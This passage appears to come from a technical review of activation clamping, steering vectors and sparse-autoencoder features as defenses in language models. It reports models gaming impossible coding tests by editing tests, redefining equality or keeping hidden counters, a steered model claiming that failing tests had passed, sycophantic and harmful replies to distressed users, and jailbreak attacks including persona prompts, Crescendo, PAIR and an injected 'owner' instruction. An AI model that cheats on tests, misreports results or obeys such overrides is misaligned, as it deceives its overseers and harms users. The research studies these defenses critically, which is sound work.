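A percentile depends on what is in the collection. Adding 100 more pirates and poets to the list of roles would move the 25th percentile even though the model and its assistant character had not changed. Kutsyk and Zieliński describe their calibration as comparable, but they placed the threshold between outputs labeled as wanted and unwanted. This ties the threshold to the errors it is meant to prevent, but it requires examples of the unwanted behavior, which a developer may not have in advance.

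Lu and colleagues do not report what share of ordinary assistant tokens the clamp changes. The share could differ from the rough estimate of half for whole responses, because the calibration seems to use one averaged projection per response, while the clamp acts on individual tokens, which vary more than averages do. A response whose average is well above the floor could still contain many tokens below it, and the clamp would raise each of them.

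To choose the layers, they tried clamping blocks of neighboring layers at different depths. The blocks were 4, 8 or 16 layers wide in Qwen and 8, 16 or 24 in Llama. The best blocks were layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80, so in both models the clamp starts about 70% of the way through.

It is hard to tell why clamping one layer was not enough, because Lu and colleagues give no scores for a single layer and their smallest block had four layers. Scores for one, two and four layers would help, especially with measurements of the projection just after the last clamped layer. If the projection fell again within a layer or two, that would suggest later layers were restoring what the clamp had removed.

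### Results on jailbreaks and benchmarks

In a test of 1,100 persona jailbreaks, the clamp reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering performance on the four capability benchmarks. Jailbreaks of this kind had succeeded 65.3 to 88.5% of the time against the unprotected models.

Other accounts of the same work give a smaller reduction. Anthropic's summary puts it at roughly 50%. *Assistants That Assist Consistently*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the rates themselves:

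| Model | Harmful answers, no clamp | Harmful answers, with clamp | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 83% | 41% | 51% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65% | 33% | 49% |

A 60% cut would have left Qwen at 33% and Llama at 26%. The 60% figure may come from another setting in the sweep that blocked more jailbreaks but did worse elsewhere. "About half" is the safer description of the clamp that Lu and colleagues recommend.

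Halving the rate is a large effect. The rates fell by 42 and 32 percentage points, whereas with 1,100 prompts chance might shift a rate by about three points either way. But the clamped models still answered harmfully at least a third of the time, compared with 0.5 to 4.5% without a jailbreak, even though the clamp held every token to a typical assistant value at 8 or 16 layers. Some of what makes a persona jailbreak work must therefore lie outside this direction or these layers. The jailbreaks tested were existing prompts, written without knowledge of the clamp.

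The table has no row for Gemma because Lu and colleagues published no clamping setting for it. They used Gemma to build the axis, measure drift and test steering, so the study covers three models, but its evidence on clamping comes from two. Gemma also seems to have been the easiest of the three to jailbreak, because the highest unprotected jailbreak rate was 88.5% and neither of the other two models reached that.

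The DeepLearning.AI article reports that the clamped models kept their original level on all four benchmarks and sometimes improved. Qwen rose from 81 to 83% on GSM8k's arithmetic problems, and Llama rose from 83.1 to 84.1 on EQ-Bench, which tests emotional intelligence. Lu and colleagues had included EQ-Bench because they suspected the clamp might weaken "soft skills". Scores held steady on IFEval, which tests instruction following, and MMLU Pro, which tests general knowledge.

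I would not read the improvements as real, and neither should a developer hoping for a free upgrade.

Lu and colleagues used 1,000 GSM8k problems, which gives a margin of error of about 2.4 points at a score of 81%, and only 171 from EQ-Bench. Switching between standard software libraries lowered their scores by 2 to 3%, as much as the clamp appeared to raise them. The same margins apply to losses, so the benchmarks rule out serious damage but could miss a drop of a point or two.

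Lu and colleagues also chose the setting using the same jailbreaks and benchmarks on which they report its performance. They tried many combinations of threshold, depth and width, added up the changes on the four benchmarks, and looked for the combinations that lost the least capability for a given drop in harm. This favors settings that scored well partly by chance. If 20 settings were equally good and each score had an independent random error of one point, the best would look almost two points better than it really was. The actual overestimate is probably smaller, because all the settings were tested on the same questions and so shared much of their random error.

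Choosing the setting on the same data used to evaluate it hardly threatens the jailbreak result, which is far too large to come from a lucky choice. It is a bigger problem for the claim of no capability loss, which depends on differences of a point or two. Adding the benchmark scores together also lets a gain on one offset a loss on another. An easy fix would be to choose the setting on half of the prompts and problems and report results on the other half. The study did derive the axis from the role-playing questions without using the jailbreaks, which counts in its favor.

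### Clamping along the first principal component

Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment with the first principal component of the role vectors in place of the Assistant Axis. The two directions are similar, with a cosine above 0.71 at each model's middle layer and above 0.60 at every layer. They had much the same effects when added as vectors, but in both Qwen and Llama, a floor along the principal component prevented fewer harmful answers than one along the Assistant Axis. The best settings also shifted to slightly earlier layers and a stricter threshold in Qwen, and mostly to earlier layers in Llama.

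A cosine of 0.71 is high for vectors with thousands of entries, but it means the two directions are about 45 degrees apart. Moving an activation by 1 along one direction raises its projection on the other by only 0.71. The principal component separates roles from one another, and the assistant happens to lie at one end. It is computed from the role vectors alone, whereas the Assistant Axis uses the default responses directly. The difference between the two directions may matter more for a clamp than for an added vector, because a clamp uses the direction to determine which tokens to move as well as where to move them.

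The capability scores in this comparison are harder to interpret because Lu and colleagues ran it with the software that lowered scores by 2 to 3%. They recommend the difference in means for new models, partly because a model's first component may have nothing to do with the assistant. In Llama 3.1 70B, an earlier release than the Llama in the main experiments, the average default response did not lie at either end of that component.

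### Replaying conversations that went wrong

Jailbreak prompts are deliberate attacks that last one or two turns. To study slower failures, Lu and colleagues collected a few long conversations in which the model ended up behaving badly, with a person or another model playing the user. They then replayed each conversation with the clamp on, sending the same user messages.

One conversation began with a jailbreak that cast Qwen as a broker of inside information. The projection dropped at once, and Qwen answered unethical requests. The user then asked ordinary questions about researching stocks, and the projection rose back toward the assistant without any intervention. When the user then asked about obtaining a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the attempts. With the clamp, Qwen still accepted the role of broker, but it refused the unethical requests or steered them toward legal alternatives.

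In another conversation, a user came to believe that they were awakening Qwen's consciousness. Qwen hedged at first, but by the time the user mentioned that their family was worried, Qwen was telling the user, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind." The clamped model kept hedging and nudged the user toward healthier behavior. Lu and colleagues object to the original answers because these seemed to flatter the user's beliefs without examining them. They say they would not want a model to deny outright that an AI could have experiences.

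Two conversations involved users in distress. Qwen promised to be with an increasingly isolated user forever and missed a possible allusion to suicide. After many turns of growing attachment, Llama endorsed a user's wish to leave the world behind. With the clamp, both models remained supportive but suggested contact with other people, and Llama recognized the suicidal statements as signs of serious distress. Lu and colleagues claim that the original responses were clearly inappropriate, but not that the clamped ones were the best possible.

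Lu and colleagues read the projection at the middle layer, which is layer 32 in Qwen, and apply the clamp later, at layers 46 to 53. A high reading at the clamped layers would show only that the clamp was running, because the floor forces the projection up there. The clamp can affect layer 32 only by changing the words the model writes, which the model then processes as input. So if the readings from the clamped replays also came from the middle layer, their return to the assistant's range reflects a change in the conversation itself.

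Fixing the user's messages makes the comparison clean in one respect, since any difference in the answers must come from the model. The test is also fairly hard, because the messages come from a user whom the original model had encouraged for many turns. The clamped model faces the full escalation even if its own replies would have calmed the user down. The latest message largely determines a model's position on the axis, so the replay keeps the main known cause of drift in place.

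A replay cannot show how the conversation would have gone, because the user's turns are fixed. A real person who received a cautious answer in turn five would not send the same turn six. They might feel relieved, argue, or leave for a more agreeable chatbot. Lu and colleagues report that the mismatch did not badly disrupt the flow, but a user who thanks the model for a promise it never made is not realistic. Whether the clamp would protect a vulnerable person depends on how that person would react to the changed answers, which a replay leaves out.

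The replays also need a control, because a model's answers vary from one run to the next. Lu and colleagues picked these conversations because the model had behaved badly in them, so some of the worst replies might have been milder on a second run even without the clamp. Replaying each conversation 20 times with the clamp and 20 times without would separate the clamp's effect from this variation, but the paper describes no such comparison. The conversations are also not a fresh test of the chosen setting, since Lu and colleagues used them to confirm their choice after the benchmark sweep.

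A public demonstration on the interpretability site Neuronpedia, built in collaboration with Anthropic, lets visitors chat with the ordinary and the clamped Llama side by side. Unlike a fixed script, this lets visitors respond to what each model writes. A controlled version that randomly assigned many users to one model or the other would be a much better test of whether the floor helps in long conversations.

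## Caps against added vectors: the reward-hacking experiments

Anthropic clamped activations rather than adding a vector out of concern that a constant push could harm a model's abilities. The closest test of this comes from a different problem, cheating on programming tests. In October 2026, Meek and colleagues compared caps, floors and added vectors on one model, Qwen3.5-27B. Caps and added vectors both nearly eliminated the cheating, and added vectors did at least as well as caps on almost every measure.

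### Tasks that a model can pass only by cheating

Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure of success without doing what the measure stands for. A coding agent, a model that can edit files and run programs, often has to pass a set of tests, and deleting a failing test may be easier than fixing the bug. Counting such cases is usually hard because honest and dishonest solutions both pass. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem in *ImpossibleBench* by using tests that no honest solution can pass, so any program that passes them has cheated. They had a language model add a contradiction to existing programming problems, such as one test requiring f(2) to equal 4 and another requiring it to equal 5.

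Models cheated on the tests by editing them, writing special code for the tested inputs, redefining "equals" so that every comparison came out true, or keeping a hidden counter so that the same call returned 4 the first time and 5 the second.

Meek and colleagues used 103 contradictory tasks of this kind, built from competition-style problems. Qwen attempted each task once and cheated on 42. Attempts took up to 120 turns, roughly 80,000 tokens and about three hours on a high-end chip, so the samples are small. The researchers used 24 of the 42 cheating runs to derive the steering directions and 8 to choose the layer and thresholds. They put the tasks from the other 10 into the test set, along with 20 tasks on which Qwen had not cheated. Qwen had cheated on a third of the test tasks, compared with 41% of the full collection, so the selection did not favor tasks that had already led to cheating.

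Each setting had 60 runs, two on each of the 30 test tasks. It also had two runs on the original, solvable version of each problem, as a check on capability.

### Three kinds of direction

For the difference-in-means direction, a second language model, GLM-5, labeled sentences in Qwen's reasoning that headed toward a hack and sentences that declined one. (Its hack labels agreed only moderately well with human ones, with an F1 score of 0.78.) Meek and colleagues compared the average activation of each kind of sentence with the rest of the same run, then averaged over runs. This gave a hack vector and a decline vector with a cosine of 0.35, so the two had a good deal in common. Both kinds of sentence tend to come when the model is about to stop thinking and act. To remove the common part, they scaled both vectors to length one and subtracted:

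u ∝ v_hack − v_decline

The result is perpendicular to the sum of the two vectors, because (v_hack + v_decline) · (v_hack − v_decline) = 1 − 1 = 0.

The optimized directions came from a search instead of an average. Meek and colleagues collected 108 sentences in which Qwen committed to a hack. At the point where each sentence began, they adjusted a vector to make that sentence less likely and six honest alternatives more likely, such as a resolution not to cheat and to submit an honest attempt. If p(yₖ) is the probability the steered model gives to the kth token of a sentence, the losses are:

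honest sentence: −Σ log p(yₖ)

hacking sentence: −Σ log(1 − p(yₖ))

Training changed only the vector and stopped optimizing for a sentence once its loss fell below a target of 5. Without such a target, training might keep lowering the loss on a few sentences until the model's text became incoherent.

The experiments used two optimized vectors, one trained with addition in place and the other trained *through* a cap at −8. Training through a cap means the cap runs during training, so the loss depends on what the capped model would write. Tokens with projections below −8 pass unchanged and have no influence on the vector. For the others, a small change to the vector alters both how far the cap moves them and in which direction. Training can therefore optimize one vector both to detect which activations to change and to set the direction of the change. A clamp needs a vector that does both,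 and neither a probe nor a difference in means reliably provides one.

The loss does not reward leaving tokens unedited. A vector that puts nearly every token above −8 steers the whole text, yet it scores as well as a selective vector if it produces the right sentences. The search also started from a random direction, along which most projections probably lie near zero, so the cap may have edited almost every token at the start. Possible remedies would be to penalize the number of edited tokens or to train the threshold as well. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) similarly trains the strength of an added vector together with its direction, so that nobody has to search for the strength afterward.

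The last direction came from a written specification of nine principles against reward hacking, one of which ranks honest failure above dishonest success. Meek and colleagues put the specification in the prompt, and Qwen cited it in 141 of 146 runs. To compute the direction, they took the average activation over the reasoning passages that cited the principles and subtracted the average over the rest of the reasoning. Ordinary reasoning contains little of this content, so they used a floor to add it, whereas the other directions called for a cap.

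All of the edits acted at layer 35, on every token of reasoning the model generated.

### What 60 runs can show

The table gives the main settings, with 90% intervals in parentheses. "Honest" is the share of runs on the contradictory tasks that ended with a program that followed the problem description and therefore failed the tests.

| Setting | Cheated | Honest | Solved the originals |
|---|---|---|---|
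| No edit | 27% (18–37) | 60% (49–70) | 75% (65–83) |
| Difference in means, cap at −8 | 3% (1–10) | 72% (61–80) | 77% (67–84) |
| Difference in means, cap at −12 | 0% (0–4) | 75% (65–83) | 72% (61–80) |
| Difference in means, adding −6 | 0% (0–4) | 78% (68–86) | 77% (67–84) |
| Optimized, cap at −8 | 2% (0–7) | 75% (65–83) | 63% (53–73) |
| Optimized, adding 16 | 0% (0–4) | 92% (84–96) | 82% (72–88) |
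| Specification vector, floor at 16.5 | 10% (5–18) | 58% (48–68) | 73% (63–82) |
| Specification vector, adding 8 | 3% (1–10) | 80% (70–87) | 72% (61–80) |
| Specification in the prompt | 2% (0–7) | 78% (68–86) | 77% (67–84) |

Qwen cheated in 16 of the 60 runs without an edit, but in two or fewer under most of these settings.

The differences between the successful methods may be due to chance. The difference-in-means cap at −8 let through two cheating runs, and adding −6 let through none, but two cheating runs split at random between those settings would both land on the same side about half the time. The solve rates don't separate the methods either, since each has a margin of error of around ten points. Even the 82% for optimized addition is only four more solved runs than the unedited model's total, and the neighboring strengths, 12 and 20, solved 77% and 72%. Meek and colleagues describe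 the 82% as a slight increase in capability, but it looks more like a chance high among the many settings tested. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) studies how to select and validate a usable range of strengths, and a fresh set of tasks would be the natural check here.

Combining settings makes the comparison slightly more informative. With the five difference-in-means caps that Meek and colleagues tried, from 0 to −16, the model solved 224 of 300 original problems (75%). With the four additions, it solved 173 of 240 (72%), a difference well within chance. For the optimized vectors, it solved 66% with the three caps and 77% with the three additions. If all the runs were independent, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 40, which is suggestive evidence in favor of addition.

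Caps and added vectors differ most clearly in how often the model submits honestly. This matters once cheating is close to zero, because a model that doesn't cheat may still do nothing useful. With the difference-in-means cap at −12, Qwen never cheated, but a quarter of its runs ended without an honest submission. Under the GLM-5 judge's rules, those include runs in which the model never submitted anything. With the optimized additions, 165 of 180 runs (92%) ended in an honest submission, compared with 140 of 180 (78%) with the optimized caps. Both were trained on the same sentences about submitting honestly, so the training text can't explain the gap, but their different learning rates might.

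Floors reduced cheating the least. With the specification floor at thresholds of 5 and 10, the cheating rate was 22% and 20%, barely below the starting rate. Adding the same vector at a strength of 8 cut it to 3%. A floor above 10 might have worked better.

### Are smaller edits safer?

These results are hard to reconcile with the usual argument for clamping. Meek and colleagues make that argument more carefully than most, giving three reasons why a cap should in principle beat an added vector: its edits are small, it edits only some tokens, and its effects are easier to predict.

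The case for small edits rests on the idea that a model works well on activations like those in training and badly on unfamiliar ones. *Why Steering Works* (2026) explicitly assumes that ordinary activations lie near some surface, and that a larger added vector pushes them further off it and so reduces the model's abilities.

To test this, one needs a way to say how large an edit is. Meek and colleagues use the Mahalanobis length, which measures a move against the amount that activations normally vary in that direction. A step of a given size counts as small where activations vary widely and as large where they hardly vary at all. If Σ is the covariance matrix, which records this variation, the length of a move δ is:

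√(δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ)

In the earlier toy example, activations have a standard deviation of 3 from left to right and 1 up and down. If the two directions are uncorrelated, a step of 1 to the right has a length of 1/3, and a step of 1 upward has a length of 1. A step of 1 along v = (0.6, 0.8) has a length of √(0.6²/9 + 0.8²), or about 0.82. Meek and colleagues averaged this length over all reasoning tokens, edited or not, in five runs per setting and called the average the push.

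The push measures how far an edit moves a token, but not whether the edit makes the token more unusual. Suppose a cap brings a token from five standard deviations above average down to three, and an added vector moves an average token to two below. Both edits have a length of 2, but the cap moves its token toward the average while the added vector moves its token away from it. If anything, the measure is biased against caps that trim high values.

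Meek and colleagues report that their caps disturb activations less than addition does. However, the solve rates show not much harm from addition for the caps to avoid. An added vector's push is proportional to its strength, so going from −2 to −8 along the difference-in-means direction quadruples it. The solve rates at −2, −4, −6 and −8 were 72, 70, 77 and 70%, with no sign of a decline. Addition surely does damage at some strength, but in these experiments it stopped the cheating at a strength well below that.

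The argument for editing fewer tokens is that each edit adds risk. Suppose each edit has a 1-in-100,000 chance of derailing a run. Over 80,000 tokens, editing every one would derail about 55% of runs, while editing one token in 20 would derail about 4%. If risk had accumulated like this, the additions would have solved far fewer problems than the caps along the same direction, but they didn't. The risk per edit may be tiny, or a model that writes one odd token may usually recover because it has thousands more in which to correct the mistake.

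It is also unclear how selective a useful cap can be. Encouragingly, the highest projection in a recent stretch of reasoning predicted a cheating edit better than the average projection did. Cheating seems to follow brief spikes, which a cap removes. But there were still six cheating runs with a cap at 0, and the number reached zero only at −12. Lower caps edit more of the text, so the caps that worked best were also the least selective.

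Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, found a more basic problem with fixed thresholds. They built a direction from short stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, with no cheating in them, and tracked activations' projection onto it in Qwen3.6-27B, a close relative of the model that Meek and colleagues used. In runs that ended in cheating, the projection rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the activation's length over the ten turns before the cheating. However, 73% of the runs that never cheated also reached the level at which the others cheated, so a cap at that level would have edited most of the honest runs too. Meek and colleagues' direction may separate the two groups better, because it came from sentences about hacking, whereas this one tracks how badly the work is going. If the rise matters more than the level, a threshold based on each run's earlier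 turns might work better than a fixed one.

Where the edits act may matter as much as how many there are. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* reports that steering the prompt's tokens led to less hacking and higher accuracy than steering the response's tokens. Bao and colleagues also got better results from vectors that act only on the prompt, while Meek and colleagues edited only the model's reasoning. If editing the prompt works better, there is less to gain from a clamp that activates only at a rare moment late in a long run.

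Predictability is the strongest of the three reasons because a cap guarantees that no projection at layer 35 exceeds the threshold, which leaves a developer with a smaller range of activations to understand. Meek and colleagues acknowledge that reducing variation could hurt performance over many generations, but they saw no such harm. The model's behavior, however, was no more predictable with caps than with added vectors. Under both methods, the number of cheating runs fell smoothly enough to work with. It went 6, 3, 2, 0, 0 as the cap fell from 0 to −16 in steps of 4, and 2, 1, 0, 0 as the added strength grew from −2 to −8 in steps of 2.

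So even if the premises are all right, they may make no difference on tasks like these. Meek and colleagues note that addition has similar effects and is the simplest of the methods. The evidence for addition also comes from more models, while the evidence for caps against reward hacking comes from only one. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues reduced cheating by subtracting their direction in GPT-OSS-20B (from 18.7% to 4.0%) and Gemma-4-31B (from 42% to 20%), as well as in Qwen. Subtraction had no effect on a second Gemma task, where the instructions left it unclear whether the shortcut was forbidden.

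### A failure that none of these measures would catch

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues also found that steering can look much more effective than it is. They subtracted a vector from Qwen's activations on a task where it cheated 97% of the time. Cheating fell to 39% when the vector was a quarter as long as the activation, and to zero when it was half as long. But the model had stopped cheating because it no longer detected that it was failing. In 13 of 20 runs at the higher strength, it repeatedly wrote that the test had passed, even right after output reporting that it had failed.

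The same model still solved the solvable version of the task in all 20 attempts. Measuring the solve rate can't reveal this problem, because a model that treats a solvable task as solved is usually right.

Meek and colleagues also used a solve rate to check capability. Their honesty measure doesn't show whether the model knew or admitted that it had failed, because the judge assessed whether the final program followed the problem description. A model that mistook every failure for success could therefore get perfect scores in all three columns of the table.

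Meek and colleagues used a method called the J-lens to find the words associated with each end of their hacking direction. The hacking end corresponded to words such as "trick" and "disguised", and the opposite end, toward which the edits push, corresponded to the Chinese for "confirm" and "correct". Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues found that their direction suppresses the word "confirm" and the Chinese for "no problem", so subtracting it should promote them. Both edits may therefore partly add a signal that all is well. Word lists like these are weak evidence. Counting how often the steered model's final messages report that the tests failed would be easy and would give much better evidence.

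A cap could have an advantage over an added vector here, because it leaves alone any token already far enough toward the "all is well" end. Whether this helps depends on the threshold, and a cap as low as −16 may push the model nearly as far as addition does.

### The specification prompt

Putting the nine principles in the prompt worked about as well as the best caps, with 2% cheating and 77% of the original problems solved. This is consistent with Zhong and colleagues' finding that stricter wording cut GPT-5's cheating on contradictory tasks from 92% to 1%, although OpenAI's o3 still cheated 33% of the time under the strictest prompt.

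Meek and colleagues expect prompts to be less reliable than steering in realistic use, where conversations grow very long, software compresses the history and agents may receive conflicting instructions. They may be right, but the prompt remained effective in their own runs, which lasted up to 120 turns.

Their direct evidence comes from an adversarial instruction. They kept the principles in the system prompt and added a note to the user's message, supposedly from the task's owner, which said that "your only goal is to make the provided tests pass" and told the model to disregard any rule that got in the way. The note undid most of the prompt's benefit, even though one of the principles says that no instruction can override the ban on gaming the tests.

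They conclude that a prompt is less robust than an edit to the activations. The experiment supports only half of that conclusion, because they tried the instruction on the specification prompt but not on a capped or otherwise steered model, so the result does not show that steering resists it. They also did not try it on the model without any protection, which might then cheat more than 27% of the time. What counts as cheating is also debatable once the owner of a task has asked only for passing tests. A simple next step would be to run the same 30 tasks with the instruction and a cap. Adding a run with both a cap and the principles would show whether the two protections reinforce each other.

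### From code to ordinary writing

Meek and colleagues also tested their edits on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset by Taylor and colleagues in which each request states an easily exploited measure for grading the answer, such as a count of keywords that a model could stuff into an essay. The researchers chose thresholds and strengths on 91 of 400 prompts and tested on the other 309. They used GLM-5 to judge whether each answer gamed the measure and whether it was degenerate, meaning empty, cut off or stuck in a loop.

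| Setting | Gamed the measure | Degenerate | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 42% (38–47) | 4% (2–6) | 54% (50–59) |
| Retrained optimized vector, cap at −15 | 23% (19–27) | 3% (2–5) | 74% (70–78) |
| Retrained optimized vector, cap at −25 | 18% (15–22) | 8% (6–11) | 74% (70–78) |
| Retrained optimized vector, adding 24 | 12% (10–16) | 6% (4–8) | 82% (78–85) |
| Retrained optimized vector, adding 28 | 6% (4–8) | 11% (8–14) | 83% (80–87) |
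| Difference in means, adding −24 | 28% (24–32) | 1% (0–2) | 72% (67–76) |

The best addition left 6% of answers gaming the measure and the best cap left 18%, a difference too large to be chance with 309 prompts. Unlike on the coding tasks, strong steering also visibly damaged the answers, nearly tripling the rate of degenerate ones at the highest strength. Adding 24 produced less gaming than the cap at −25, with a slightly lower rate of degenerate answers, even though caps ought to do better when strong steering does damage. The cap at −15 kept degenerate answers at 3% but left nearly twice as much gaming as adding 24.

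The transfer from coding is only partial. Projections fell in a different range on these prompts, so Meek and colleagues had to choose new thresholds and strengths. They also retrained the optimized vectors with new honest sentences, since there was no program to submit, but still took the hacking sentences from code. The original optimized vectors did less well. Capping at −3 left gaming at 34%, and adding them at strength 20 left it at 23%, with 11% of answers degenerate. The results include no cap along the difference-in-means direction, so the comparison between caps and addition depends entirely on the optimized vectors.

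The difference-in-means direction seems to involve more than gaming tests. Meek and colleagues added it while Qwen wrote short stories in which a character has a reason to lie when asked a question, such as whether a stereo was already broken before shipping. Across six stories with 20 versions each, the character lied 33% of the time with no steering and 56% with a strong push toward hacking. An equally strong push away from hacking lowered the rate only to 27%, a drop that could be chance. In one story, about a job candidate with an inflated résumé, the character lied more often with that push, in 18 of 20 versions compared with 14 without it.

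## Clamping the features of a sparse autoencoder

A difference in means captures every difference between two sets of texts, which may be why the direction that Meek and colleagues built from examples of cheating on tests also affected how often fictional characters lied. Developers can look for something narrower with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features seem to match a recognizable topic or behavior, so a developer can try to clamp only the relevant one.

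### Encoding, editing and decoding

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, write the two steps of an SAE essentially like this, for an activation h:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder in the first line computes an activation zᵢ for each feature i. The function σ sets low values to zero, so most features are off for any given token. The decoder multiplies each zᵢ by that feature's direction dᵢ, a column of W_dec, and adds up the results. Training pushes the reconstruction ĥ to be close to h and penalizes the SAE for using many features.

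To clamp feature i, the code replaces zᵢ with a chosen value c and then decodes. The reconstruction is never exact, so there is also an error, e = h − ĥ, to deal with. If the code passes on only the edited reconstruction, the model loses whatever the SAE missed, even on tokens where the clamp changed nothing. This can be a substantial loss. In the SAEs that Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *REINS*, trained for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the error averaged 11% of the variance in the activations. Adding e back to the edited reconstruction avoids the problem, and everything then cancels except the edited feature:

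h ← h + (c − zᵢ)dᵢ

This edit has the same form as the clamps on dense directions, except that an SAE feature has separate vectors for detection and editing. The encoder measures zᵢ with one vector, and the edit moves the activation along the other, dᵢ. A difference in means provides only one vector for both.

Clamping a sparse autoencoder feature gives a weaker guarantee than a dense clamp along a unit vector, which always reaches its target. Suppose that moving an activation by 1 along dᵢ raises the encoder's value for the feature by only 0.8. Setting the feature from 3 to 12 adds 9dᵢ to the activation, but running the encoder again gives 3 + 7.2 = 10.2.

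### Setting a feature is not the same as bounding it

"Feature clamping" usually means setting a feature to a constant. If a feature has activations of 0, 3 and 15 on three tokens, setting it to 12 changes all three activations to 12. A floor at 12 would raise only the first two, and a cap at 12 would lower only the third.

Setting a feature to a high constant and giving it a high floor are nearly the same edit, because the feature is off on most tokens. Both add about 12dᵢ almost everywhere, which is close to additive steering. A cap changes only the few tokens where the feature is strongly active. Feature activations normally can't be negative, so setting a feature to zero is the same as capping it at zero.

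Because a sparse feature is zero on most tokens, a cap on it changes few of them, while a floor above zero changes most. A floor on a refusal feature has to raise the feature from zero on almost every harmless token, whereas a floor on the Assistant Axis shifts many ordinary tokens only slightly.

### One feature for refusal

In an early demonstration in 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found features in Claude 3 Sonnet and showed that clamping them could steer the model. Later that year, Durmus and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tested whether steering features related to social bias could make a model less biased. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) cite that study's warnings that steering could produce the intended behavior but also harm overall performance, and that a description of the texts that activate a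 feature might not predict what steering it would do.

O'Brien and colleagues wanted to strengthen refusal in Phi-3 Mini, a small chat model. They trained an SAE on the residual stream after the sixth layer, with 24,576 features, of which 32 could be active per token. To find candidates, they asked the model for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail and listed the 52 features that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They then clamped each feature to 12 on 250 prompts from WildGuard, a set of safe and unsafe requests, and chose feature 22373, which raised refusals of unsafe prompts the most. During steering they added the SAE's reconstruction error back.

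The table gives results on the full WildGuard test and on two capability benchmarks, MMLU (the predecessor of MMLU Pro) and GSM8K.

| Setting | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Feature 22373 at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature 22373 at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |
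| Feature 20528 at 12 | 79.1% | 19.5% | 57.5% | 76.9% |
| Both features at 12 | 98.8% | 90.3% | 26.0% | 8.3% |

Clamping feature 22373 made the model refuse far more unsafe prompts. It also helped against Crescendo, an attack in which another model works toward a harmful request over up to ten turns. Clamping the feature to 12 lowered the attack's average success rate from 55.9% to 32.6%, though the safety instructions alone lowered it to 29.4%.

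Refusals don't explain the large losses on MMLU and GSM8K. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the benchmark answers, but the steered model strongly favored option C on MMLU's multiple-choice questions. The damage also isn't specific to the refusal feature. Clamping a feature for Western philosophy hurt the benchmarks as much or more, and led the model to credit Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The SAE's reconstruction error doesn't explain the losses either, because replacing activations with their unedited reconstructions lowered MMLU only from 68.8 to 66.5% and raised GSM8K to 85.7%. The likely cause is the edit itself, which made a large change to the activations at nearly every token.

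The choice of feature made the results worse. A useful safeguard should widen the gap between the refusal rates for unsafe and safe prompts, which was 52 points without an edit. Feature 22373 left the gap at 50 points when clamped at 10 and shrank it to 28 when clamped at 12, so it mostly made the model refuse more prompts of both kinds. Feature 20528 widened the gap to 60 points. The search on 250 prompts had already shown this difference, but O'Brien and colleagues ranked the features only by refusals of unsafe prompts.

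Smaller values were much less harmful. In Llama 3.1 8B, setting a refusal feature to 1.5 raised refusals of unsafe prompts from 59.8% to 72.8% and refusals of safe ones from 3.1% to 6.9%. The MMLU score fell by 2.4 points and the GSM8K score rose slightly. When the feature was set to 3, the GSM8K score fell to 7%. The usable range for a single feature can evidently be narrow, and performance can drop sharply above it.

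### Choosing features by their effects

A feature's activity during a refusal is weak evidence that it causes the refusal, since features for politeness or punctuation are active then too. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (May 2025), Yeo, Prakash and colleagues selected features more strictly in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They first computed a refusal direction by difference-in-means and kept the ten features per layer whose directions were closest to it. They then used gradients to estimate how much each remaining feature contributed to the model starting its answer with "I", as in "I cannot", and kept the top 20.

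Similarity to the refusal direction alone missed the important features in Gemma, and the gradient method alone often picked irrelevant ones when it could choose from the whole SAE. Combining the two steps gave a small set of features that could switch refusal off with little damage to reasoning, apart from a drop on one Llama benchmark. Yeo and colleagues call their edit clamping, but they multiplied the features' activations by a constant, such as −3 in Gemma. Multiplying an activation of zero leaves it at zero, so this edit could not have reactivated a refusal feature that a jailbreak had completely suppressed.

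Their experiments also separated features for harm from features for refusal. Intervening on the harm features suppressed about half of the later refusal features in both models, while intervening on random features suppressed 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama. Jailbreaks also suppressed refusal features. A safeguard might therefore fail because the harm features don't activate, or because they activate but the refusal features stay low.

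*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi et al., February 2026) introduces CC-Delta, a defense that selects features by comparing the same harmful request on its own and inside a jailbreak. The comparison covers only the tokens of the request, which are identical in both prompts, so any difference in their features must come from the surrounding text. For each pair of prompts, CC-Delta subtracts the average feature activations in the jailbreak from those in the plain request. It then uses a statistical test to keep the features that shift consistently in one direction, and ranks features with large, steady shifts above those with erratic ones.

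If Δᵢ is the average shift of feature i, the defense changes each selected feature by:

zᵢ ← zᵢ + αΔᵢ

It then decodes and adds the reconstruction error back. α sets the strength. Assogba and colleagues learned the shifts from 2,020 pairs covering five jailbreak templates and tested them on thirteen attacks in four models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Eight of the attacks were not used to learn the shifts, including PAIR, in which an attacking model repeatedly rewrites a prompt based on the target's answers.

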